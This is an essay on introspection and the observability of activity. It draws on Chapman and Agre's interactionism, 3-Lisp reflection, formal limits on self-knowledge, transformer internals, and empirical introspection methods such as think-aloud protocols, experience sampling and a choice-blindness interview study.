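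They explain imagination with an arrangement that needs fewer resources. One part of the system sends made-up signals along the wires that normally carry the results of perception, and the rest responds as if something had happened in the world. This resembles Carruthers's theory in that both make self-knowledge depend on images and inner speech arriving through perceptual channels.

Chapman and Agre did not test whether the brain is like this, but the conditional part of their argument holds for any machine. If no information about a value reaches the part that produces reports, the reports cannot depend on that value.

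### A program that can read its own interpreter

Brian Cantwell Smith, who drew the distinction between introspection and reflection, had earlier designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, in which the necessary connections do exist. An interpreter is a program that runs another program step by step. As it works, it keeps track of the current expression, the current values of the variables (the environment) and what remains to be done with the result (the continuation). Smith (1982) pointed out in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* that programs ordinarily have no access to this information. A program cannot determine, for example, how long the interpreter has been working on the current problem or what caused it to start the current procedure.

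3-Lisp lets a programmer define reflective procedures, which run at the interpreter's own level. Smith's thesis includes a simple one called VARIABLE. Suppose A is 3, B is 4, and the interpreter reaches the expression `(+ (VARIABLE A) B)`, which adds two terms.

1. To get the first term, the interpreter looks up VARIABLE and finds that it is reflective.
2. The interpreter hands VARIABLE the unprocessed name A, the environment, which lists A as 3 and B as 4, and the continuation, which is waiting for the first number in the sum.
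3. VARIABLE looks up A in the environment and passes 3 to the continuation.
4. The interpreter resumes its ordinary work, finds that B is 4, and returns 7.

Writing A would have given the same answer, but VARIABLE gets it by reading the interpreter's state. Other reflective procedures change what the interpreter does next. QUIT, for example, discards the continuation. Given an expression that adds 1 to the result of dividing `(QUIT)` by 0, 3-Lisp returns "QUIT!" without attempting the division.

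This works because Smith gave the language a description of its own interpreter, written in 3-Lisp, and connected that description to the interpreter's actual operation. Any general-purpose programming language can run a model of its own interpreter, but without such a connection, changing the model does not change the real interpreter. Smith compared this to a canoeist who capsizes and works out that he should have leaned downstream. The canoeist's reflection is useless if he can't remember what he was doing before he capsized, or if it doesn't affect how he paddles afterwards. Smith argued that this connection must be built into a language's core, because programmers cannot add it later from within the language.

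Even in 3-Lisp, a procedure reads the state that the process below it was in "just a moment earlier", not its own present state. VARIABLE, for example, receives a name and an environment, and holds both in a separate environment of its own. A reflective procedure one level higher could read that separate environment, but it would have another of its own.

In principle, 3-Lisp is an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one beneath it. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) explains how a finite computer can run it. At almost every level, the interpreter is only running the standard interpreter code, so the computer need not create that level until a user's program has something unusual to do there. It can then construct the state the level would have had and continue. Some operations remain hidden at every level, including error handling,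 input and output, and the recovery of unused memory.

A program can have access to its interpreter's state without understanding it. 3-Lisp supplies so much detail that a program trying to identify its own general method would have to separate that method from minor points of spelling and syntax. The details also depend on a theory of how Lisp works. Smith noted that other theories don't use environments, so a language based on one of them would give its programs a different description of themselves.

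### Limits that no design removes

Logic allows a program to contain a full description of its own text. This follows from what is now called the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. One form of the theorem states that for every computable function f(p, x) of a program p and an input x, there is a program e that, given x, computes f(e, x). In other words, if something can be computed from a program's text, some program can compute it from its own text. For example, a program can print itself or count its own instructions without being given its text.

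A program that stored a complete copy of itself would need another copy inside the copy, and so on. There is a way round this, which also works in English:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line, because the quotation supplies both halves. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some programs can reproduce their own text, but not that any given program can. A program's text also doesn't show how far a particular run has got.

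A running system's current state is harder to describe from within. A machine with 10 bits of memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If it uses 4 of those bits to describe itself, it can hold 16 different descriptions. The other 6 bits can take 64 combinations of values, and if all of them are possible alongside each description, then each description is compatible with 64 states of the whole machine. The self-printing program avoids this problem because it has only one fixed text to reproduce.

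The machine can describe itself more precisely by keeping its description matched to the rest of its memory. If the 4 bits always copy 4 of the other 6, each description leaves only 4 possible states, which differ in the two uncopied bits. The description would be complete only if the 4 bits determined all 6, and the machine would then have only 16 states to describe.

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). He considered a measuring instrument that is part of the system it measures. Each reading stands for a set of states that the whole system might be in, and the instrument must show that same reading in every one of them. If two possible states of the whole system differ only outside the instrument, the reading is the same in both and cannot distinguish them. The argument doesn't depend on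 bits, and it covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. It does not apply to an instrument outside the system.

A system can also fail to predict its own actions because the prediction affects what it does. A machine with two buttons could be built to predict which one it will press and then press the other. Any prediction it completes before acting will be wrong, however much it knows about itself. An outside observer can still predict the machine correctly, as long as the machine can't compute the observer's forecast and act against it. Kleene's theorem implies that for any program meant to predict what other programs do, there is a program that runs the predictor on its own text and does the opposite. But the button machine is a special case, because its prediction causes it to do the opposite. People who predict that they will have coffee tomorrow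 usually don't set out to falsify the prediction. The button machine can also accurately record afterwards what it predicted and which button it pressed.

These results rule out a complete description of a system's present state within the system itself, and infallible self-prediction for agents that defy their predictions. They do not rule out partial or delayed access. A complete record needs enough storage even if it is delayed, since 4 bits cannot store a 10-bit state, past or present. With 10 extra bits, the machine could copy its original memory in full, but the copy would be out of date as soon as that memory changed, and it would not cover the extra storage. 3-Lisp similarly uses more memory for each level of reflection.

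The formal limits therefore explain very little about the failures in psychology experiments. To know why she chose a pair of stockings, a shopper needs one fact about how their position affected her, not a complete description of her brain. No theorem prevents a brain from recording that fact.

### What a transformer can read of its own state

Most current language models are transformers. These usually represent each token as a row of numbers, and each layer adds its results to that row. Later layers can use what earlier layers added for the same token, although further additions may obscure it. They cannot use an earlier layer's internal calculations unless these affected what it added. Earlier layers cannot use anything from later ones in the same pass, because they have already finished.

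Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens. At each layer, it combines numbers computed from the current token's row and the rows of earlier tokens as they enter that layer. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a state first appears at layer 50 while the model is processing one token. When the model processes the next token, layer 51 is the first that can read that state, which leaves ten layers to turn it into a report. A state that first appears at layer 10 leaves fifty. There is some evidence that the preferences that models can report are present in their earlier layers.

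The state can also influence which token the model produces, and that token is then fed into the first layer. But this route carries little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas a row of 8,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 128,000 bits.

A model rereading its own text is in a position like the one Carruthers describes, since it has to interpret its own words as it would anyone else's. Attention provides something closer to the extra connections that Chapman and Agre thought would require so many resources. The model already uses these connections to predict text, so no additional connections are needed. The analogy with people is loose, since the layers of a transformer are not separate mental faculties. Even with such connections, a model can give a grounded report only if training has also produced a way of turning the relevant activations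 into accurate words, and experiments have to test whether it has.

The weights are less accessible. A layer passes on only the results of using them, and countless different weights could have produced the same result from the same inputs. Weights do leave traces in the activations. If fine-tuning has given a model a habit, the activations will differ when something triggers it, and later layers may be able to use that difference. But the model cannot look up the weights responsible. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can reproduce its own text, but ordinary training does not aim to produce such a program. A developer could in principle supply the weights as text, but ten billion weights would take at least ten billion tokens, far more than current models accept at once. The model would also be reading them from the outside, as an engineer does.

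## Why might activity be observable when its mechanism is not?

A cook who cannot observe how her brain picks the next step can still see the pan, the knife and her own hands, and so can anyone else in the kitchen. Philip Agre and David Chapman thought that much thinking happens partly in visible activity like this. Chapman has since argued that people can study and improve how they think without knowing how the brain does it. He draws on ethnomethodology, a field founded by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel to study how people make their everyday activity understandable to one another.

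Chapman does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most thinking and acting is a rapid causal loop between a person and their surroundings (Agre and Chapman).
2. The part of the loop outside the head is open to view (Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks).
3. People understand what others are doing without looking inside their heads, so an observer can too (Chapman, drawing on ethnomethodology).
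4. Therefore people can observe, understand and improve an activity without knowing the mechanism behind it (Chapman).

In *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, the unfinished book he publishes on Meaningness, Chapman gives the example of working out a problem with pencil and paper. To multiply 37 by 24, someone might write 148 for 37 × 4, write 740 beneath it for 37 × 20, and add the two to get 888. She reads each number back a moment after writing it. If she forgets the zero and writes 74, she will get 222, and anyone looking at the page can find the mistake. Nobody can see how she knew that 7 × 4 is 28. (A language model that reads back its own written working is in a similar loop, though that does not settle what the working reveals.)

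Garfinkel and Sacks described everyday activities as "observable and reportable", meaning that people carry them out in ways that others can recognise and talk about. Crabtree's *On the Practical Availability of Work-Practice* quotes Sacks's remark that people could "go and see for themselves" whether many of his results were right.

Even the way someone sees an object can become visible. *Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988) describes a friend teaching a small group to fold paper cranes. She told them to make the legs skinnier, but the finished cranes have no legs, and the paper at that stage was a flat diamond with an easy-to-miss slit. The learners who first saw the two halves as legs showed the others by holding one in each hand and making them walk.

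Chapman jokingly calls his claim about understanding other people the Fundamental Theorem of Ethnomethodology. On Meaningness, he gives the example of a breakfast where a friend noticed him looking around the table. She asked "jam?", he nodded, and she passed it to him. If she had guessed wrong, he could have shaken his head and kept looking.

She understood that he wanted jam, but she learned nothing about how his brain had produced the wish or directed his eyes. The example therefore supports the idea that people can understand an activity from outside, but it doesn't show that they can understand the process behind it. It also doesn't show that she managed without mindreading in Peter Carruthers's sense, since that faculty is supposed to work out what people want.

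### Mentalism and interactionism

In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) contrasted two ways of talking about people. One is mentalism, which he defined as any psychology or philosophy that relies on metaphors of inside and outside. In these metaphors, the mind has contents, and a boundary separates them from the world. Perception crosses it inward and behaviour crosses it outward. A mentalist tends to explain an ability by putting something in the head. For example, a mentalist would say that people must have a model of the world inside them to think about it.

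Interactionism relies on metaphors such as conversation, participation and routine. It looks for structures and processes that cross the boundary of the head. Agre regarded a process entirely inside the head as an unusual special case, though he did not deny that people have minds or that they sometimes sit and think.

In artificial intelligence, the word "search" had come to mean a procedure that runs through possibilities inside a computer. In ordinary English, a search might be someone rummaging on a messy workbench for tin-snips. Agre found that when a technical idea of this sort failed him, the idea he wanted was often closer to the ordinary meaning.

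Chapman's opponents, whom he calls cognitivists, hold that activity is best understood through mental representations and the mechanisms that operate on them, because these cause people's actions. Behaviourists had looked for the causes in outside events, and Chapman presents interactionism as a third option. Agre (1997), in *Machinery and dynamics*, instead grouped behaviourism with cognitivism as mentalist. The two disagreed about what lay between stimulus and response, but both pictured a boundary with stimuli going in and responses coming out.

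Agre mainly argued against a view of planning that AI researchers had inherited from a 1960 book by Eugene Galanter, Karl Pribram and George Miller, the psychologist behind the maiden-name example. In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre (1997) summarised this view as the claim that activity is organised because people construct plans and carry them out. He thought that people mostly improvise, continually deciding afresh what to do. Their days still fall into routines because their surroundings stay much the same. People do use plans, but they have to work out most of the details as they go. For example, Agre's one-sentence directions from his flat to the subway did not mention a fence on the way or explain how to cross a road.

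Herbert Simon, one of the founders of cognitive science, gave a famous illustration of the interactionist idea. An ant crossing rough ground follows a complicated path, but it may only be avoiding each obstacle as it meets it. Most of the path's complexity comes from the ground. Agre admired the example but complained that Simon dropped the idea a page later, when he turned to how people solve arithmetic puzzles in their heads.

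### Routines that nothing in the head represents

Suppose five bowls are stacked in the order A, B, C, D, E from the top, and their owner uses only C and E. She takes out C, washes it and puts it back on top, which gives C, A, B, D, E. After she uses E, the order is E, C, A, B, D. From then on, C and E stay in the top two places. She has sorted her bowls by use without meaning to. A complete list of her intentions would include putting each clean bowl on top, but it need not include sorting.

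Agre called this kind of regularity a dynamic. A dynamic depends on both the person and the world. In his example of stacked bowls, it depends on a person's habit of returning bowls to the top and on the way stacks stay in order. He stressed that a dynamic is a theorist's description, not a structure in anybody's head. Most dynamics are unintended, and people usually fail to notice them.

When Chapman alphabetised his spice shelf, he found fourteen bottles of galangal, which had accumulated in a similar way. Even perfect introspection on one of his shopping trips would have shown him only a belief that galangal was hard to get and an intention to buy some. The problem was that he acted on them when his shelf already held plenty. *Lifeworld Analysis*, by Agre and Ian Horswill, argues more generally that nobody can tell whether a pattern of behaviour suits an agent without knowing the agent's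 environment.

This is a stronger claim than the one about the burden of extra connections in the brain. Even a mind that could easily read all its own contents would not find a representation of the habit, because it has none. It might still work the habit out. Chapman and Agre allowed that he could have discovered it by imagining several shopping trips in a row, if he had thought to do so and had imagined them accurately. Someone who remembered every purchase perfectly could have discovered it by counting. In both cases the person would be using information from their own mind to reason about their dealings with the world, so introspection could contribute to the discovery without being enough for it.

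Chapman later added a note that the number of bottles was possibly an exaggeration. The argument would work as well with six.

### Improving a routine by describing it

In their paper on Meaningness, presented in 1986, Chapman and Agre wrote that the first step in improving a routine is to make some aspect of it explicit. In their example, someone vacuums a dining room by moving one piece of furniture, cleaning the floor there, and going on to the next. Once she describes this as alternating between moving furniture and vacuuming, it may occur to her to move all the furniture first. She does not need to know how her brain produces the alternation.

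Nobody timed the two methods, and the paper claims only that separating the steps is sometimes better. Chapman and Agre suggested that rhythm could be a clue that an activity is repeating itself, but they did not know how people notice such patterns in general. In his thesis, Agre added that writing out a description of an action was generally enough to make him see something he had overlooked about it.

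One winter Agre started leaving his coat on a filing cabinet outside his office. On the first day the coat caught in the door and stopped it from closing. On the second day it caught again, but he knew at once what was wrong. On the third he moved the coat out of the way as he turned to go in, and on the fourth he put it well clear of the door. Each day he applied the lesson earlier in the routine. He was sure that noticing this kind of shift made it happen faster, though he couldn't say why.

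Other people can prompt the discovery. Brian Cantwell Smith described a dinner guest who tells the same story twice, and Chapman and Agre added the bored faces that make him notice. They compared this with the psychoanalytic idea that a mother's face acts as a mirror for her baby. But the guest can't learn what he has done from bored faces alone, because his friends may just be tired. He also has to remember enough of the evening to recognise that he has already told this story. Reflection through the world may therefore need some memory of one's own actions, but it does not need access to whatever caused them.

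Knowing the mechanism still helps with some problems. A driver who keeps clipping the gatepost on her left can notice the pattern and take more care. If the cause is a blind spot, she also needs an eye test.

### Thinking with closed eyes

Chapman admits that people sometimes think best while sitting still with their eyes closed, but he considers such cases rare. He gives no count, and closed eyes are a poor test of whether someone is thinking without using their surroundings. Someone recalling her mother's maiden name may be looking at the wallpaper, but nothing in the room helps her find the name. An observer could watch her face indefinitely without learning how she recalled it.

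Chapman and Agre suggested in 1986 that private thinking of this kind develops from dealing with the world. In their account of imagination, such thinking works like ordinary activity, except that the situation is imaginary. They thought inner speech develops in a similar way.

If they are right, studying visible activity gives some idea of how people think in private. The argument for observing activity is still weakest for silent thought, because the evidence would be indirect. Nobody else can see an imagined scene. The thinker can report the images and words that come to mind, but these are products of her thinking, and she can't check her steps as she could on paper. If she drops the zero while multiplying 37 by 24 in her head, she may get 222 and never find out where she went wrong.

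### What an observer has to know

Chapman accepts that his Fundamental Theorem holds only for observers with the right background knowledge. Someone who knows no molecular biology will not understand much of what happens in a molecular biologist's laboratory, even with a clear view of the bench. Garfinkel required ethnomethodologists to become competent in an activity before describing it. Chapman does not claim to be an authority on their work, and he warns in Meaningness' *The ethnomethodological flip* that they might disagree with how he defines their field.

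In a case Crabtree reports from Amsterdam, conversation analysts, who study how people organise talk, were discussing a medical consultation and thought the doctor was failing to take up some of the patient's complaints. A group member from a nursing school saw that some of the doctor's later questions were pursuing those complaints. The patient apparently had not noticed this either, since she repeated some of them. So participants in a conversation do not always understand each other, and an expert observer may see more than a participant does.

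The meaning of a remark also depends on what people are trying to do. The title of Chapman's book comes from a conversation in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The other person says yes and, when asked where, replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. This reply is unhelpful to someone who is thirsty, but in a biochemistry laboratory it could be a useful warning to someone about to store a chemical that moisture would ruin. Someone reading only a transcript could not tell which it was.

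Observers can also impose an order that isn't there. Garfinkel warned that researchers who sort behaviour into categories using coding instructions may produce a persuasive account of how a workplace runs without detecting how it actually runs. People who look for routines in their own lives could make the same mistake.

### Does the pattern explain anything?

Agre insisted that a dynamic does not cause anything. Bowls sink because somebody keeps putting other bowls on top of them, and "sinking" only describes the result. The interactionist account still seems to explain the order of the bowls, not just redescribe it, because anyone who knows which bowls get used and where they go afterwards can work out the final order and predict that the unused bowls would rise if the owner returned clean ones to the bottom. The account does not explain why the owner prefers bowl C or how she remembers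 to put it away.

An interactional explanation can also compete with one based on people's character. Visitors to Agre's building at MIT remarked that its residents seemed rude, because they pressed the button to close the lift doors after barely checking whether anyone was coming. Agre attributed the habit to the way the lifts worked. When someone called a lift, every lift passing in the right direction stopped, so passengers whose lift stopped on the way often waited for nobody, and residents learned not to wait. The habit had lasted for nearly ten years even though the residents kept changing, which the lifts explain better than the residents' characters do. Reprogramming the lifts would have been a stronger test of this explanation.

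The general claims are harder to test. Agre complained that anyone who looks for plans can find them in every human activity, but the same is true of interaction. Chapman says his book offers an "understanding", which supplies useful distinctions, and that only a theory is simply true or false. Evidence can still count against an understanding, for instance by showing that two things it treats as the same lead to different results. But the book makes few specific factual claims about everyday reasoning and mostly relies on readers recognising what it describes. They may well recognise it, but their agreement cannot establish the first step of the argument, which is a claim about how much of human thinking involves the outside world.

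### Different causes of the same pattern

In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, anyone who tallied the choices could see that people favoured the pair on the right, although no shopper mentioned position. This supports, better than the anecdotes do, the idea that observers can see a pattern that the people producing it cannot. The experimenters knew from the arrangement that position mattered, but the tally did not reveal why, so they had to guess.

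Chapman's account of the galangal has the same gap. Fourteen bottles on a shelf show that he kept buying it, but not that he remembered, on each visit, how hard it was to find. He reported that reason after seeing the bottles, and people offer plausible reasons like this whether or not they are correct. He might have bought some of the bottles because the shop kept galangal next to the till.

Clark (2008) pictures a nineteenth-century toy that reproduces part of human walking with two pieces of wire. Each wire forms a leg and an arm, and the arms swing in opposition to the legs. Toys of this type need no motor because gravity and the shape of the body keep them moving down a slope. Someone watching a film of the toy could think it had a motor and a controller. They could check by looking inside it or putting it on level ground. Watching an activity can suggest possible causes, but choosing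 between them usually takes an experiment or a look at the mechanism.

Agre knew that a dynamic does not determine the mechanism behind it. He proposed working backwards from observed activity to the simplest machinery that could take part in it. He and Chapman built Pengi, a program that plays a video game by continually computing what to do next. Pengi identifies objects by their role in its current activity and does not use a detailed internal model of the game. It showed that fairly simple machinery can produce quick, flexible play, but not that people play the same way, because brains need not use the simplest machinery that would work.

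### Dreyfus and the cognitivists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also argued against explaining action by rules in the head. As Agre summarised it, people can apply a rule only because a background of unspoken understanding lets them judge whether and how it fits the situation. A computer without that background would need more rules for applying its rules, and then rules for applying those. According to Agre, most AI researchers found the argument incomprehensible, partly because they tried to read every description of human experience as a specification for a machine.

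Dreyfus also rejected the paper that Chapman and Agre wrote under his influence. In 2022, Chapman came across the letter in which Dreyfus did so. He now calls the criticism entirely correct and says he needed at least a few years to understand it. In 2017, he had written that their line of research ended because of personal circumstances and historical accidents, not because of flaws in the ideas.

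Much of the paper proposes mental machinery, such as the network of simple processors and the mechanism for imagining scenes. An admirer of Dreyfus would now find these proposals the easiest part to give up, and the case for observing activity doesn't depend on them. Chapman mostly ignores mechanisms in his later book, but he cites the paper there to support the idea that everyday activity should come first in explanations of thinking, so he presumably did not abandon that part.

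In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon published a cognitivist reply in *Cognitive Science*. They argued that people and programs that respond flexibly to their surroundings still use symbols. For example, a pattern inside the program Pengi that stands for the bee chasing the player is a symbol by their definition, even though it identifies the bee only by what the bee is doing to the player. They concluded that the existing theory of symbols could account for the behaviour that interactionists thought it could not.

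Lucy Suchman replied in the same journal. She was an anthropologist whose work on people struggling to use a photocopier had helped start the dispute. She objected that Vera and Simon had turned a question about how people act, together and with the things around them, into one about processes inside the head. She saw plans and other symbols as among the things people use during an activity, so she thought researchers should study how people use them.

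Vera and Simon were probably right that Pengi uses symbols, given their definition of a symbol, but the definition is so broad that almost any useful program would meet it. Their argument is also compatible with the claim that people can observe patterns of activity that nothing in the head represents. A shopper whose brain works entirely by symbols could accumulate fourteen bottles of galangal without having a symbol for the habit, just as Simon's ant can follow a winding path without a map of it. Their reply does challenge the idea that interactionists can explain skilled action while saying little about the mechanism. Explaining why Pengi moves left when a bee approaches requires looking at the program as well as the game.

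## Can disciplined attention make one's own activity visible?

People can overlook a routine for years even when the evidence is in plain sight, so studying one's own activity requires a deliberate method of attending to it. The first experimental psychologists trained people to describe their experience in the laboratory, but by about 1910, trained observers in two laboratories had reached opposite conclusions about what thinking is like. Anyone who proposes a new method has to explain why it would do better.

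### The dispute over imageless thought

At Würzburg in Germany, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues gave observers a short task and then asked what had gone through their minds. In experiments published in 1901, Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. They could describe sensations and stray images but found nothing in their experience that amounted to judging. Later observers, who answered questions or responded to words, reported moments of thought that contained no picture, word or bodily feeling. Psychologists called these imageless thoughts.

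Edward Titchener, who ran the laboratory at Cornell University, believed that a trained observer could break any experience down into sensations, images and simple feelings. He often thought in pictures himself, and the idea of meaning appeared to him as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft. When his observers looked for imageless thoughts, they found faint images and slight muscular strains. Titchener concluded that the Würzburg observers had missed these, or had described what they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking it. But the Cornell observers may equally have found sensations because Titchener had told them to expect some.

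No third person could settle this disagreement, as they could settle one about the length of a table by measuring it, and each side could blame the other's training. Wilhelm Wundt, who had founded the first psychological laboratory, objected that people cannot think hard about a question and watch themselves thinking at the same time.

Training worked better where the teacher knew the right answer. Titchener's laboratory manual taught students to hear difference tones. When notes of 1,000 and 1,200 cycles per second sound loudly together, many people can learn to hear a faint third note at 200, the difference between them. An instructor could calculate the pitch beforehand and check whether a student had found it, but could not calculate whether a student's thought had an image in it.

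Philosophers of mind still disagreed in 2002 about whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond images and feelings. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) reports that after a seminar for professionals in the field spent a week on this and other questions, 17 participants said that it does and 8 disagreed.

### Agre's notebook

As a graduate student at MIT, Philip Agre was studying planning and wanted real examples, so he began filling a notebook with detailed stories from his daily life. Artificial intelligence researchers often looked into their own minds for ideas and judged those ideas by whether the resulting program worked. Agre's method differed from theirs and from that of the laboratory observers. He remembered a particular piece of activity, such as washing the dishes, and wrote down what had happened, rather than trying to observe a mental process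 as it happened.

With David Chapman, he turned this into a method they called intermediation. His notes on what he called "hassles" show how it worked:

1. While Agre was washing dishes, some cutlery kept slipping towards the waste-disposal unit in the sink.
2. He wrote down the episode in as much detail as he could remember.
3. He gave this sort of trouble a name. A hassle was a small bit of trouble that keeps recurring in a routine, and he noted what made the larger pattern of dishwashing fit that description.
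4. He then began to notice hassles in other activities without looking for them, especially ones that resembled those in the notebook.

The method is named after its terms, which worked best at an intermediate level of abstraction. For example, "hassle" covers more than cutlery in a drain, but much less than "problem". Agre did this regularly for a couple of years. As he noticed more, he formed new concepts, wrote about those, and noticed still more.

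Anyone present could have checked most of what he recorded, such as whether a fork had slid into the drain. The detail also helped, because it is hard to fill a page about one evening's washing-up with general beliefs about washing-up. But he was often the only witness, he relied on his memory, and he had no rule for deciding which episodes to write down. So his notebook could show that a kind of trouble occurs, but not how common it is.

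Agre accepted the objection that someone who looks for hassles will find them, but said that writing out a whole episode also raised endless other questions, often unrelated to what he had been looking for. This is a reasonable reply, since a concept may determine which episode gets into the notebook without determining everything that happened in it. He also said the observations pushed him away from the ideas about planning that he had been taught, which would be odd if he had only been finding what he expected.

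His reply does not address the problem that divided Würzburg and Cornell, where people who had learned different concepts reported different things. Agre found that he could no longer explain his thinking to anyone except a few patient friends, especially Chapman. One could test the method by teaching two groups different vocabularies, showing them the same film of someone washing up, and seeing whether they still agreed about what happened.

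### Thinking aloud

Silent thought leaves no visible traces, so a notebook is of little use for observing it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued that people can report what they are currently attending to, recommended having them talk while they work. The participant practises on an easy problem and then says whatever comes to mind while solving the real one. The experimenter does little except say "keep talking" when the participant falls silent, and doesn't ask for explanations.

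Someone multiplying 37 by 24 in her head might say aloud, "four sevens are twenty-eight, carry the two". If she later forgets a zero, a listener can hear where she went wrong. A recording of her speech gives the intermediate products in order, with the same limits as a page of written working.

The main protection against invention is that she has little time and no reason to make up a story. Researchers can also work out beforehand which intermediate results each way of solving the problem would produce, then check whether her words fit her pauses, mistakes and final answer.

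Reporting one's thoughts aloud might change them. Ericsson and Simon predicted that simply thinking aloud would only slow people down, but that explaining their thinking would change what they did. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons between people who gave verbal reports and people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made people slower but had almost no effect on how well they did, while people who had to explain their thinking tended to do better than those who worked in silence. However, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues had reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at puzzles that depend on sudden insight, though later experimenters did not always find this. Even when scores are equal, the thinking may have changed, because people can reach the same answer in different ways.

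### A beeper at random moments

Thinking aloud suits a task with steps, but to study ordinary life, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random times through an earphone. They note down what they were experiencing in the last moment before the beep, usually about six times a day. Within a day or so, an interviewer goes through each moment with them. The cycle repeats over several days, and Hurlburt treats the early samples largely as practice.

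Because the beeps are random, participants can't choose moments that fit their opinion of themselves. They also have to remember only an instant, which they write down at once. In the interview, Hurlburt asks what they were experiencing at the moment of the beep and discourages general remarks about what they usually think or feel.

In a 2008 study of 30 students, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in about a quarter of the samples, though some students' samples contained none. In about a fifth of the samples, students reported a definite thought without words, images or other symbols. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking, and it sounds much like the imageless thought of Würzburg. He and Candice Monson re-examined the old reports and argued that observers in both laboratories had described much the same experiences, but the psychologists in charge disagreed about how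 to classify them.

If so, the observers did better than their reputation suggests, and the trouble came from theory. But a sceptic can object to Hurlburt's method, as people did to Külpe's and Titchener's, because his participants learn over several interviews what kind of answer he wants. Schwitzgebel tried the method with him by interviewing a woman about her experiences at the beeps, and in 2007 they published the transcripts with their disagreements. Schwitzgebel thought the method better than most but still doubted many of the details she gave.

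At each beep, a person notices the content of that moment, which is a product, but learns nothing about what caused it. Over many beeps, though, patterns can emerge, much as they did on Chapman's spice shelf. If nine of a man's thirty beeps interrupt a worry about money, he has learned something about how he spends his days, even if he doesn't know why he worries.

### Guided interviews and switched photographs

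The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed an interview to help people describe how they did something, and Claire Petitmengin brought it into cognitive science. The interviewer chooses a particular occasion and helps the person return to it by asking what they were seeing, hearing and feeling. When the person seems to be reliving it, the interviewer asks what they did first, what happened next, and how they did each step. Each round of questions goes into finer detail.

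To guard against invented answers, the interviewer never suggests an answer and never asks "why", because people respond to that question with justifications. Interviewers also watch for signs that the person is remembering a particular event. The eyes lose focus, speech slows, and the person moves from general statements to concrete ones about what "I" did. These signs may show that someone is trying to remember, but not that the memory is correct.

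In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tested the interview on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has handed them the photograph they rejected. Thirty management and engineering students each chose the more attractive face from 15 pairs, with no time limit. Each student explained six choices, and in three of those the experimenter had secretly switched the photograph.

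For two of the three switched choices, the experimenter immediately handed back the wrong photograph and asked the student to look at it carefully and say why they had chosen it. For the other, the photograph lay face down during a guided interview about the choice, which lasted between 17 and 45 minutes, and the student turned it over afterwards. The interview came after the first, second or third switch, depending on the student. If a student spotted a switch on seeing the photograph, the session ended. Otherwise, the experimenters later asked whether anything had seemed odd, explained the trick, and asked the student to pick out the switched faces.

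| When students detected the switch | After a guided interview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 8 | 5 |
| Later, immediately and clearly | 9 | 4 |
| Later, less clearly | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 25 | 48 |

In the study by Petitmengin and colleagues, students detected 80% of the switches after a guided interview and 33% without one. (Elsewhere the paper gives the totals as 24 and 46.) The fair comparison for the 80% is this 33%, not the rate of about 20% that the paper also cites, which comes from the original card-trick experiment of 2005 and excludes every trial that followed a participant's first detection. Most detections in each group came only at the end of the session. Even after the interview, students objected to the wrong photograph on the spot in just 32% of cases.

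The difference is still striking, because the interviewed students had not seen the face for at least fifteen minutes, and we would expect them to remember it less well. They had not studied it any harder either, since they chose in about three seconds and couldn't know that an interview was coming.

### Did the students see why they chose?

Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can access their decision processes by recalling the moment of choice and focusing on how they chose. They reasoned that students who caught the switch must have remembered the moment accurately, so their descriptions of the choice were probably accurate too.

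The descriptions from guided interviews were fuller, averaging about 2,900 words compared with 208 for the short reports. Students who gave short reports mostly talked about the face in front of them. After a guided interview, they also described things they had done, such as mentally laying one face over the other or imagining how a woman would react if they said hello.

But a student can catch the switch simply by remembering the face, without knowing why they chose it. Petitmengin and colleagues themselves attributed the detections to the repeated requests to recall the pictures, and the rich descriptions to the number of questions. These are separate effects, so detecting a switch does not guarantee a rich description, or vice versa.

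Their results fit this reading rather well. Of the 20 students who caught the switch after an interview, 16 described having kept a mental picture of a face while choosing. None of the four students they analysed who missed it described doing so. Yet three of the four had described their choice in rich and consistent detail, which the researchers took as a sign that the descriptions were authentic. If the descriptions were authentic, failing to catch the switch is weak evidence of how well someone has described a choice, and catching it presumably is too.

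The interview with a student called Rodolphe shows how much the questions could uncover. He had chosen between two women's faces in two seconds. He remembered the chosen woman's black hair and white skin, and light falling from the left. At first he said he had told himself that the other woman would need something special to compete with her. When the interviewer asked how that thought had come about, he called it "mostly a reflex", then decided that he hadn't put it into words at all. He may have corrected an exaggeration, or replaced one story with another. He still couldn't tell what had made him favour that face.

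Decision times give the descriptions a little independent support. Students who said they had decided immediately took 1.2 seconds on average, and those who said they had struggled took 4.5, so they were right about roughly how hard the choice had been. Petitmengin and colleagues suggested recording eye movements to check finer claims, such as which face a student had looked at first, but did not do so in this experiment.

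The interview may also have made students more willing to speak up. In a second experiment by Grassi and colleagues, which used grey photographs of women's faces, participants later picked out 29% of the switches they had not mentioned when they happened, compared with 83% for colour photographs. A long conversation that treats a student as the authority on their own experience could make it easier to contradict the experimenter. This can't be the whole explanation, because everyone had the same chance to speak at the end. Of the switches they had not caught on the spot, students later identified 12 of 17 after an interview and 11 of 43 without one.

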